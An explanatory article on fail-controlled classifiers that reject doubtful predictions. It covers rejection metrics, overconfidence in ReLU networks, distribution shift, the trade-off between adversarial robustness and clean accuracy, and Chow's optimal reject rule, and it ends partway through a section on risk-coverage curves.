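# Fail-controlled classifiers: accurate on familiar data, safe when they fail

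## What is a fail-controlled classifier, and how is it scored?

A fail-controlled classifier is a machine-learning classifier with added checks that withhold an answer when it is probably wrong. An ordinary classifier answers every time, and its errors pass into the system that uses it, such as a car's braking control or a network monitor. A fail-controlled one gives a correct label, a wrong label, or a rejection, which signals to the surrounding system that the prediction was withheld. The aim is to reject as many wrong labels as possible while keeping the correct ones. The name comes from dependability engineering, the branch of computing that deals with systems people have to rely on. Researchers in Florence and Trondheim applied it to classifiers in the 2020s.

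### Ordinary classifiers and where they go wrong

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input may be a photograph or a row of measurements (tabular data), and the classes may be kinds of road sign, or "normal" and "attack" for computer network traffic. Developers build the classifier from a training set, usually inputs labeled with the right answers, and then measure it on a test set kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly.

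Most classifiers compute class probabilities before choosing a label. In the usual form, which Khokhar describes in a 2026 doctoral thesis on fail-controlled classifiers, each class gets a positive number, the numbers sum to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. If a network monitor computes 0.91 for "normal" and 0.09 for "attack", the label is "normal". With 0.51 and 0.49 the label is still "normal", so the label alone doesn't show how close the two probabilities were. And because the probabilities must sum to 1 over the listed classes, an input that belongs to none of them still gets a label.

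Test accuracy is a good guide only for in-distribution data, that is, data from the same source as the training set. In use, a classifier meets other things:

- An **unknown input** is unlike the training data (many authors say "out-of-distribution"), for example a fourth kind of network attack when the training set held only three.
- A **distribution shift** is a change between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use, as when a road-sign classifier built from summer photographs stays in service through the winter.
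- An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a stop sign with stickers placed so that the label comes out as a speed limit.

These three terms overlap. A shift is a property of a whole stream of data, while the other two terms describe single inputs, and a shifted stream can consist mostly of inputs that look ordinary individually. None of the three guarantees an error. For example, a new attack may resemble an old one closely enough for the classifier to correctly label it "attack".

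### Choosing how to fail

Dependability engineers have long had to build systems from imperfect components. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gave them a common vocabulary. It defines a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. In a content failure, the delivered information is wrong. In a timing failure, it arrives too early or too late. If both content and timing are wrong, the service may halt, which includes the special case of silence (no output at all), or it may become erratic and babble.

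They also distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones, which do not. The warning mechanism can itself go wrong by missing a failure or raising a false alarm. Finally, they sort failures by severity. The harm from a minor failure is about equal to the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude greater.

A fail-controlled system fails only in the modes its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent. To an acceptable extent, a fail-silent system fails only by going silent, and a fail-safe system fails only in minor ways. All three definitions allow failures, but the engineer chooses what form they take.

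A misclassification is a content failure, and typically an unsignalled one, since a wrong label looks just like a right one. The proposal is for classifiers to replace it with an omission failure, meaning that they give no output where one was due. Avižienis and colleagues use "omission" differently, for a fault in which a person fails to act, and do not list omission failure among their failure modes. Their closest match for a rejection is a signalled failure, because the surrounding system does get a message. Rejection alone does not make a classifier fail-safe. A train can stop if it gets no answer, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the severity of a rejection depends on the surrounding system.

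Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli first made the connection, for classifiers with two classes, in *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022). They cited the 2004 definition and used the term "fail-controlled binary classifier". Their running example is an intrusion detector on a car's internal network. A monitor alongside the detector separates predictions that are safe enough to use from the rest, which trigger a protective mechanism. In 2024, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, by Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, extended the idea to any number of classes and gave it a set of scores. A longer 2025 paper with the same main title, by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, keeps the scores, replaces the word "omission" with "rejection", and describes nine designs. The group followed this with *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*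 (2026).

The 2024 and 2025 papers start from the same goal, citing WILDS, a benchmark for distribution shift that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. The goal is a classifier that performs excellently on in-distribution data and is "also pretty robust to unknown events", in the wording of Khokhar and colleagues. Both papers acknowledge that this combination is hard to achieve and that classifiers tend to "bet" on predictions with little support. They then propose a weaker requirement. For Zoppi and colleagues, the ideal fail-controlled classifier either answers correctly or does not answer, so it can reject an unfamiliar input instead of classifying it correctly.

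The argument for accepting this is based on what the surrounding system needs. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. This limits bad outputs without requiring a minimum number of good ones. For an ordinary classifier, being 99.999% correct is the same as being 0.001% wrong. When a classifier can reject inputs, being wrong at most 0.001% of the time becomes a separate requirement, and it is far easier to meet than being correct 99.999% of the time. Khokhar gives the extreme example of a component that is right 20% of the time and rejects everything else. It never delivers a wrong output, so it can count as trustworthy, but it is unavailable 80% of the time, which is tolerable only if something else can do the job in the meantime.

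### The four-way count

The scores depend on whether the main classifier (the ordinary classifier inside, which always gives a label) is right about each test input and whether the checks let its answer through. The main classifier has accuracy α and error rate ε = 1 − α. The checks split each of these into the share they let through and the share they block.

Take 10,000 test inputs on which the main classifier makes 1,000 errors. The checks reject 1,200 predictions, of which 800 would have been errors.

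| | Main classifier right | Main classifier wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given | αw = 0.86 (8,600) | εw = 0.02 (200) | 1 − φ = 0.88 (8,800) |
| Answer withheld | φc = 0.04 (400) | φm = 0.08 (800) | φ = 0.12 (1,200) |
| Sum | α = 0.90 (9,000) | ε = 0.10 (1,000) | 1 (10,000) |

In the 2004 taxonomy's terms, φm represents signalled failures, φc represents false alarms, and εw, the residual error, represents unsignalled failures. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, 1 − φ. Accuracy over all inputs fell from 0.90 to 0.86, which is normal because checks that only withhold answers cannot add correct ones.

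The columns add up this way only if every answer the system gives comes from the main classifier. In designs that combine several classifiers, another one may supply the final label, which can correct the main classifier's error or introduce a new one. Khokhar and colleagues therefore allow for "corner cases" in which αw exceeds α, a possibility the 2024 paper had ruled out.

Two compound scores summarise the table. The error reduction, which the papers write as ε drop, is the share of the main classifier's errors that the checks catch:

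ε drop = (ε − εw) / ε = φm / ε = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80

The rejection precision, or φm ratio, is the share of rejections that would have been errors:

φm ratio = φm / φ = 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.67

These two measures are recall and precision from information retrieval, where the items to retrieve are the predictions that would have been errors. Both are needed because it is trivial to do well on ε drop alone. The next table compares the worked example with some policies that require no skill. The figures for random rejection are averages.

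| Policy | φ | εw | ε drop | φm ratio | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | undefined | 10% |
| Worked example | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2.3% |
| Reject 1,200 at random | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Reject 9,000 at random | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Reject everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | undefined |

A classifier that rejects every input has zero error and a perfect ε drop, but it is useless. Rejecting 90% of inputs at random also beats the worked example on both εw and ε drop. The φm ratio equals ε under random rejection, so ε is the baseline for judging it. A ratio of 0.67 is impressive when the main classifier errs on 10% of inputs, but would be no better than random rejection if it erred on 67%. φm ratios from test sets of different difficulty are therefore not directly comparable.

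### Errors among which inputs?

The last column of that table gives the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered inputs only. It equals εw / (1 − φ), or 200 / 8,800 = 2.3% in the example. Residual error divides the same 200 mistakes by all 10,000 inputs, which gives 2%. The gap is much larger for the lottery that rejects 9,000 inputs, where the residual error is 1% and the selective risk is 10%. Papers report both quantities, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge a system that rejects many inputs.

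Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, explain when each is the right one. Selective risk is a conditional probability: given that the system answered, how likely is the answer to be wrong? A patient who has just received an automated diagnosis wants this number. Residual error, which they call generalized risk, is a joint probability, the chance that any given input both gets an answer and gets a wrong one. It suits an assessment of the system as a whole, before anyone knows which inputs it will answer. (Traub and colleagues call an undetected error a "silent failure", nearly the reverse of silence in the dependability sense, where nothing comes out.)

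Most checks compute a confidence score, which ranks predictions by how likely they are to be right, and reject any prediction that scores below a threshold. The simplest confidence score is the largest class probability. With this score, a check would reject the prediction with 0.91 on "normal" at a threshold of 0.99 but accept it at 0.9 or 0.7. Each threshold yields its own four-way table, so a benchmark either fixes one threshold or summarizes results across all thresholds.

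The most common summary, AURC, is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. Traub and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Selective risk is divided by the number of accepted predictions, which is small at low coverage, so a single confident mistake can dominate the score, and a real improvement in the system can even worsen it. Their replacement, AUGRC, is the area under the curve of generalized risk, which amounts to the average of εw over all levels of coverage. For a main classifier with 10% error, AUGRC is 0.05 if the confidence scores are random and 0.005 if they rank every correct answer above every wrong one. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking on five of the six data sets.

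A third common measure is AUROC. When used to evaluate error detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not measure the classifier's accuracy, so an inaccurate classifier can have the same AUROC as an accurate one if its confidence scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones equally well.

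### What a rejection costs

The scores so far do not specify how many needless rejections an avoided error is worth. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) used the same four-way split a decade before the Florence group. It starts with the accuracy among answered inputs, which is 1 minus the selective risk, or 97.7% in the example. Two systems that reject all their errors both score a perfect 1 on this measure, even if one also rejects many correct answers.

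They added two further measures. Classification quality is the share of inputs that are either classified correctly and accepted or misclassified and rejected. In the example it is 0.86 + 0.08 = 0.94, compared with 0.90 with no rejection and 0.10 if everything is rejected. Rejection quality divides the odds of an error among rejected inputs (800 to 400) by the odds among all inputs (1,000 to 9,000), which gives 18. Random rejection gives about 1 whatever the error rate, so this measure has a built-in baseline, which the φm ratio lacks.

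Classification quality has a price list hidden in it, though. It charges a needlessly rejected answer exactly as much as a delivered error, and few people running a safety-critical system would agree to that. Condessa and colleagues therefore also consider explicit costs: 1 for an error, ρ for a rejection, nothing for a correct answer. The average cost per input is then εw + ρφ with the checks and ε without them. A line of algebra shows that the checks pay for themselves exactly when ρ is below φm / φ, which is the φm ratio. In the example, they are worth having as long as a rejection costs less than two thirds of an error. (The same costs bear on how strict the threshold should be.)

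Even this counts all errors equally, though they often differ in severity. Gharib and colleagues assume that only missed attacks lead directly to danger, while false alarms mostly make a system less available and usable. A fail-controlled classifier could cut ε by 80% by catching mostly false alarms. To rule that out, a tester has to fill in the four-way table separately for each kind of error.

### When no label is right

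All these scores depend on each input having a correct label, but the classifier has no correct label for an input from an unknown class. Suppose the classifier in the example is given 1,000 photographs of something it has no class for, and the checks reject 500. Every label would have been wrong, so ε = 1, εw = 0.5 and ε drop = 0.5. The φm ratio is 1, but it would be 1 for any checks that rejected at least one photograph, even at random, so only the rejection rate is informative on such inputs.

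Most of the unknown inputs in the tests by Khokhar and colleagues still belong to classes the classifier was trained on. They left certain attacks out of the training data, but the task was to tell normal from anomalous, so "anomalous" was still the right answer for those attacks. They also rotated photographs of flowers and added noise to them, which didn't change the correct labels. If the main classifier gets such an input right and the checks reject it, the rejection is counted in φc as a mistake of the checks. Rejecting every unfamiliar input is therefore the ideal policy when the inputs come from new classes, but it can discard correct predictions when they come from known ones.

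## Why is it hard to be accurate on familiar inputs and safe on all others?

A classifier that must always answer can still handle an unfamiliar input by predicting the right label. If it can't do that, it could give every class a low probability, so that the surrounding system can treat the label as a guess. Even the second option, which seems easier, is difficult because of the way networks compute probabilities.

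A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, f₁ to f_K, and these can be any numbers at all. The usual last step, called softmax, turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

This step keeps only the differences between scores. Scores of 10 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do scores of −10 and −15. Because the formula has no option for "none of these", an image that resembles neither animal can still get a 99% probability of being a cat if it resembles a dog even less.

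For a large family of networks, strange inputs provably do not reliably produce roughly equal scores. If they did, the probability would be spread evenly and a threshold could catch them.

### Certainty far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the proof. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

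1. Fix which units are passing numbers on and which are giving zero. Every layer then only multiplies and adds, so the score of class k is a linear function of the input x plus a constant: f_k(x) = ⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k. A different on/off pattern gives different v_k and a_k. There are finitely many patterns, so they cut the input space into finitely many regions, and each region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points).
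2. Multiply x by a growing number α. The input αx moves outward along a straight line. Convexity means that the line can't leave a region and come back later, and with finitely many regions it eventually runs out of new ones. From some α onward it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
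4. The top probability equals 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, it tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the lead grows by 0.1 for each unit of α. Ignoring the constants, the top probability is 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. Which class wins depends on the direction of x and on the network's weights, and it need not have anything to do with what the input shows.

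The result holds under mild conditions. The network must consist of piecewise linear parts, which include ReLU and leaky ReLU units, fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and max or average pooling. No two classes may have the same v_k in the last region. The result then holds for almost every direction, except where classes tie exactly for the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩. The proof does not cover transformers because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

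Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. It doesn't help here, because a lead that grows without limit still does so after the division. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting predictions whose top probability is low also fails. They conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. That is slightly too strong, because a check on the raw scores could reject implausibly large leads.

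The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because their pixel values have a fixed range. To see whether the effect carries over, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network gave some class 99.9% probability. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range, and across four data sets between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still got more than 95% confidence.

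Ordinary unfamiliar images cause a milder version of the problem. The CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. An even spread over the ten classes would have given 0.10. The drop in confidence is too small to separate the two sets well, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

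This overconfidence far from the training data is a fault of the architecture, since other classifiers don't have it. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps that are centered on the training examples and fade with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so every class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem. In the meantime, they proposed training that lowers confidence away from the data.

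### When the hospital changes

Most unfamiliar inputs are much less exotic than scaled-up noise, and ideally the classifier gets them right. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) assembled ten data sets in which the shift comes from everyday causes such as a new camera or a later year. In Camelyon17, one of the ten, the classifier decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumor. Standard training gave 93.2% accuracy on tissue from the hospitals in the training set and 70.3% on tissue from another hospital, which stained and imaged its samples differently. In CivilComments, where the classifier detects toxic online comments, accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst of the demographic groups that the benchmark tracks.

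A gap like this can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new data may be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and dense wheat heads are harder to count whatever the training data. Where they could, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by training a second model on a mixture that included the new regions and testing both models on the same images. On wheat, the second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so at least most of that gap is due to the shift. The Camelyon17 figures lack this control.

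The benchmark also can't show how often shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops. They left out others they had examined, including object recognition for driving in different places, because performance barely fell.

Training methods designed for shifted data did not close the gaps. Koh and colleagues tried three that use information about where each training example came from. On Camelyon17, all three scored lower on average than standard training. On CivilComments, the best of them raised the worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still 22 points below the average.

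Newer work attributes much of the difficulty to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with why the label is correct. Image backgrounds are a classic example, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also lists textures and clinical heuristics in medical data. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can have high average accuracy but do very badly on some subgroups, as happens on CivilComments.

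A synthetic demonstration in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much accuracy can fall when a classifier relies on a feature that stops predicting the label correctly. Each input has a shape, which predicts the label about 85% of the time in any conditions, and a color, which agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time after the shift. A classifier trained the standard way uses both features, and its accuracy drops from close to 99% on the training distribution to 14% after the shift. A classifier restricted to shape stays near 85% throughout. Real shifts are seldom that severe, but accuracy can fall in the same way in less contrived settings. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from one or five examples per class, accuracy fell step by step as the background noises became more misleading.

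Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels, which could warn an operator when accuracy is low. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on data sets where subgroups have a strong spurious correlation with the label. The failure disappeared when the benchmark tested some of the methods on one category at a time, which removes the correlation. The estimates are therefore least reliable where shortcuts harm accuracy most.

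### Accuracy on the line

Even so, accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data surprisingly well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy under a given shift. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where one percentage point is a larger proportional change in the number of correct answers or errors. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later re-creation of its test set, the line explained 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years and scored on their worst region, it explained 98.4%.

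The models ranged from nearest-neighbor classifiers to modern networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. So for these shifts, the most accurate classifier on familiar data is also likely to be the most accurate on shifted data, and there is no general conflict between the two goals. But the line usually runs below the diagonal, which means that models on it still lose accuracy when the data shift, by an amount that can be predicted from their accuracy on familiar data.

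Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95%, so testing on the familiar hospitals can't distinguish models that will work at the new one from models that will guess. The top of that range also suggests that the new hospital's images aren't intrinsically harder, which makes up for the missing control in the WILDS figures. Miller and colleagues also found weak correlations for some artificial corruptions, notably Gaussian noise.

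The relation can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features, are enough to cause this. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorize the wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on familiar data, but it becomes less accurate when those features shift. The relation is also negative in the shape-and-color example, because of a shortcut. The 99% classifier drops to 14%, while the 85% classifier stays at 85%.

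### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

An attacker is a harder test than a new hospital because the attacker looks for the change that does the most harm. Researchers usually let the attacker change every pixel value by up to a small limit, called the attack radius. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy when the attacker may alter every input within the radius. The standard defense, adversarial training, searches at each training step for the most harmful change to the training input, then adjusts the network to label the altered input correctly. This makes networks more robust but usually lowers their clean accuracy.

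Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this drop may be unavoidable. They used a toy distribution with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other features are weak. Each is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean shifted very slightly toward the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The same change barely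 affects the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can maximize both clean and robust accuracy. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ · p / (1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. At p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

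Among 10,000 inputs, the strong feature is misleading in 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so even if all of them fall on these 500 inputs, it must follow the weak features over the strong one in at least 400, or 80%. The attack makes the other 9,500 inputs look exactly like such cases from the opposite class, with the strong feature pointing to one class and the weak features to the other. The classifier follows the weak features in at least 80% of these too, and is now wrong each time. That leaves at most 1,900 right answers, or 19%. (If all 100 clean errors do fall on the 500 misleading inputs, the classifier also gets those 500 wrong under attack.) More data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution.

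The weak features play the same role as color in the earlier example. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains that robustness and accuracy trade off because using any correlation that predicts the label improves accuracy on a fixed distribution, even if that correlation breaks when conditions change.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images differ from the toy distribution. They measured the distance from each training image to the closest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, well above the usual attack radius of 0.031. The other three data sets they measured were also well separated, after they removed a handful of duplicates and very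 noisy images from two of them.

If the classes always lie at least 2r apart, giving each input the label of the closest class achieves both goals. An attacker who moves the input by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays right. In the toy distribution, the classes overlap and the bound requires an attack radius of at least twice the weak features' mean, which makes the trade-off inevitable. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and results from current training methods.

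Their experiments fit this diagnosis. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained one had 83.5% clean and 43.5% robust accuracy. On its training images, however, the adversarially trained network scored 99.8% when they were unaltered and 93% when they were attacked. It was both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but this did not generalize to new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the robust accuracy of one related method from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy.

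The weakness in this reply is that applying the closest-class rule requires knowing where each class lies, which means every possible picture of a cat and not just the few thousand in the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) formalizes this objection. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of distributions for which perfectly robust classifiers exist and perfectly accurate ones are learnable. The theorem shows that these two facts don't guarantee that a learning algorithm can find a classifier that is both. Yang and colleagues are probably right that the common image benchmarks don't force a trade-off at the usual attack radii, but anyone choosing among today's networks still faces one.

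### The price today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It reports clean and robust accuracy, but not what a normally trained classifier would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 models on the leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model for each data set. The last column gives the average drop in clean accuracy across all models on that data set's track, compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

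| Data set (attack radius) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best normally trained model | Average cost, similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. A radius of 8/255 means that each color value can change by at most 8 steps on its scale of 255. The comparison with the best normally trained model is somewhat unfair on ImageNet, because 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra training data, while some of the top normal ones did. The last column is a better measure of the accuracy lost to robustness itself, although on the CIFAR data sets Bunzel often had to substitute a related architecture. With only exact architecture matches, the difference on CIFAR-100 is 14.0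 points.

Robust models now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, and one model beats its normally trained counterpart by 0.4 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures don't cover recent methods. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy, but only over other adversarially trained networks, which had already lost clean accuracy. The add-on in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raises the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network by 5 points but slightly lowers its clean accuracy, which the paper calls a common trade-off.

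Even the top classifier in the table gets 38% of ImageNet pictures wrong when an attacker makes barely visible changes to them. Robustness within a small radius is also weak evidence of how a classifier will behave on inputs outside it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four strong robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which had 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers confidently gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier's label matched an individual person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time.

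When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so the average agreement has to be 50%. The "half the time" result does still show that none of the four reliably classified the pictures as people do. A fairer test is how often people agreed with 17 other robust models that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. Those models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

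### What rejection changes

All these methods are meant to reduce wrong answers by producing more right ones. Khokhar and colleagues observe that rejection weakens the link between the two, because would-be errors can become rejections while the main classifier's accuracy stays the same.

Tsipras and colleagues didn't consider rejection, but their toy distribution shows what it can do. We can build one classifier on the average of the weak features and another on the strong feature, and answer only when the two agree.

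| | Wrong, no attack | Rejected, no attack | Wrong, under attack | Rejected, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 0.13% | 0 | 99.87% | 0 |
| Strong feature only | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Answer if both agree | 0.007% | 5.1% | 5% | 94.9% |

Without an attack, the combination makes far fewer errors than either classifier alone. Under attack, it is wrong no more often than the robust classifier, and no other attack within the radius can raise its error rate further, since it gives a wrong output only when the strong feature is already misleading. The bound on accuracy still holds. An attacker can make the combination reject almost every input, so it gives almost no right answers under attack, though it also gives few wrong ones. Even without an attack, it rejects 5.1% of inputs, and the weak features would have given the right answer for nearly all of them.

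The combination works because the attacker can't flip the strong feature. Thresholding the confidence of the weak-feature classifier alone wouldn't help, because the attack turns the average of the weak features into its mirror image. The classifier is then exactly as confident in the wrong label on attacked inputs as it is in the right label on ordinary ones.

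## When should a classifier refuse to answer?

Answering only when two classifiers agree suits that toy distribution, but a more general rule has to weigh the risk of an error against the penalty for a rejection. C. K. Chow published the classic rule of this kind in 1970, assuming that the designer knows the true class probabilities for every input.

### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1 and a rejection c (the same cost as ρ in the four-way count). If the likeliest class has probability p, answering with it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs 1 − p on average. Any other label is less likely to be right and costs more. A rejection always costs c. Answering is worth it when 1 − p is no larger than c, which gives the rule:

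answer if p ≥ 1 − c, otherwise reject

At c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. If the top probability is 0.85, answering has an expected loss of 0.15 and rejecting has a loss of 0.1, so the classifier should reject. The network monitor's probability of 0.91 for "normal" is just above the threshold, so it answers. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the rule never rejects once c reaches 0.5.

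Chow counted all errors equally. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) give the general rule in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. The classifier computes the expected loss of each label, picks the label with the lowest, and rejects the input if that loss exceeds c. Suppose a missed attack has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.1. If the monitor gives "normal" a probability of 0.91, the expected loss is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 for the label "normal" and 0.91 for "attack". Both are about nine times the loss for rejecting, so the monitor should now reject an input that it answered when all errors counted equally.

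The rule's weak point is its assumption that the network's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.95 to its predictions on a set of inputs but is right on only 80% of them. With c = 0.1, the rule answers them all, for an average loss of 0.2, twice the loss from rejecting them.

### When nobody can price a rejection

The right value of c is often unknown. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of a car's autopilot, where it is hard to say how many needless disengagements are as bad as one wrong decision. A designer can avoid choosing c by setting the highest acceptable selective risk and maximizing coverage, or by setting the lowest acceptable coverage and minimizing selective risk.

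Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The idea of the proof takes two steps.

1. Take any optimal solution and replace its labels with the likeliest ones. The same inputs still get answers, so coverage doesn't change, and the error rate can't go up. The classifier can therefore always choose the likeliest label, and only the choice of which inputs to reject remains.
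2. Suppose a rule rejects some inputs while answering an equal share of riskier ones. Swapping the two groups keeps coverage the same and lowers the selective risk. An optimal rule therefore answers inputs in order of risk, safest first, and stops at some cutoff.

Chow's rule also answers the safest inputs up to a cutoff. The three problems differ only in how they set it.

Take a classifier that meets three kinds of input:

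| Kind of input | Share of all inputs | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% |
| Medium | 30% | 5% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% |

Suppose the selective risk may be at most 5%. Answering the easy and medium inputs gives 80% coverage and a selective risk of 2.5%, which leaves some room. The best use of that room is to answer 40% of the hard inputs, chosen at random. Coverage is then 88% and the selective risk is exactly 5%. A designer who had asked for 88% coverage at the lowest risk would have ended up with the same rule. (The random choice is needed only because all the hard inputs are equally risky. With finely graded scores, ties are rare.)

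The cutoff here falls at a 30% chance of error, as it would under Chow's rule with c = 0.3. So a designer who asks for a 5% error rate has treated a rejection as 0.3 times as bad as an error, perhaps without noticing. The 5% is also only an average, and each hard input that gets an answer still has a 30% chance of a wrong one.

When the cutoff is chosen from data, the classifier doesn't need true probabilities, and any score that ranks the inputs correctly by risk is enough. This also holds for a fixed classifier that doesn't always choose the most likely label, as long as the score ranks inputs by that classifier's own chance of error.

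### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every possible threshold, with coverage on the horizontal axis. At the right-hand end the classifier answers everything, so the curve's height there is the classifier's ordinary error rate. The threshold gets stricter toward the left. The curve for the three kinds of input starts at 8% on the right and passes through 5% at 88% coverage, 2.5% at 80% and 1% at 50%. The most coverage a risk limit allows is the largest coverage at which the curve is at or below that limit.

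The curve can be compared with two reference curves. If the scores are random, the curve is flat, because rejecting inputs at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest. If the scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one, the curve stays at zero until coverage reaches the accuracy α, then equals (v − α) / v at any larger coverage v.

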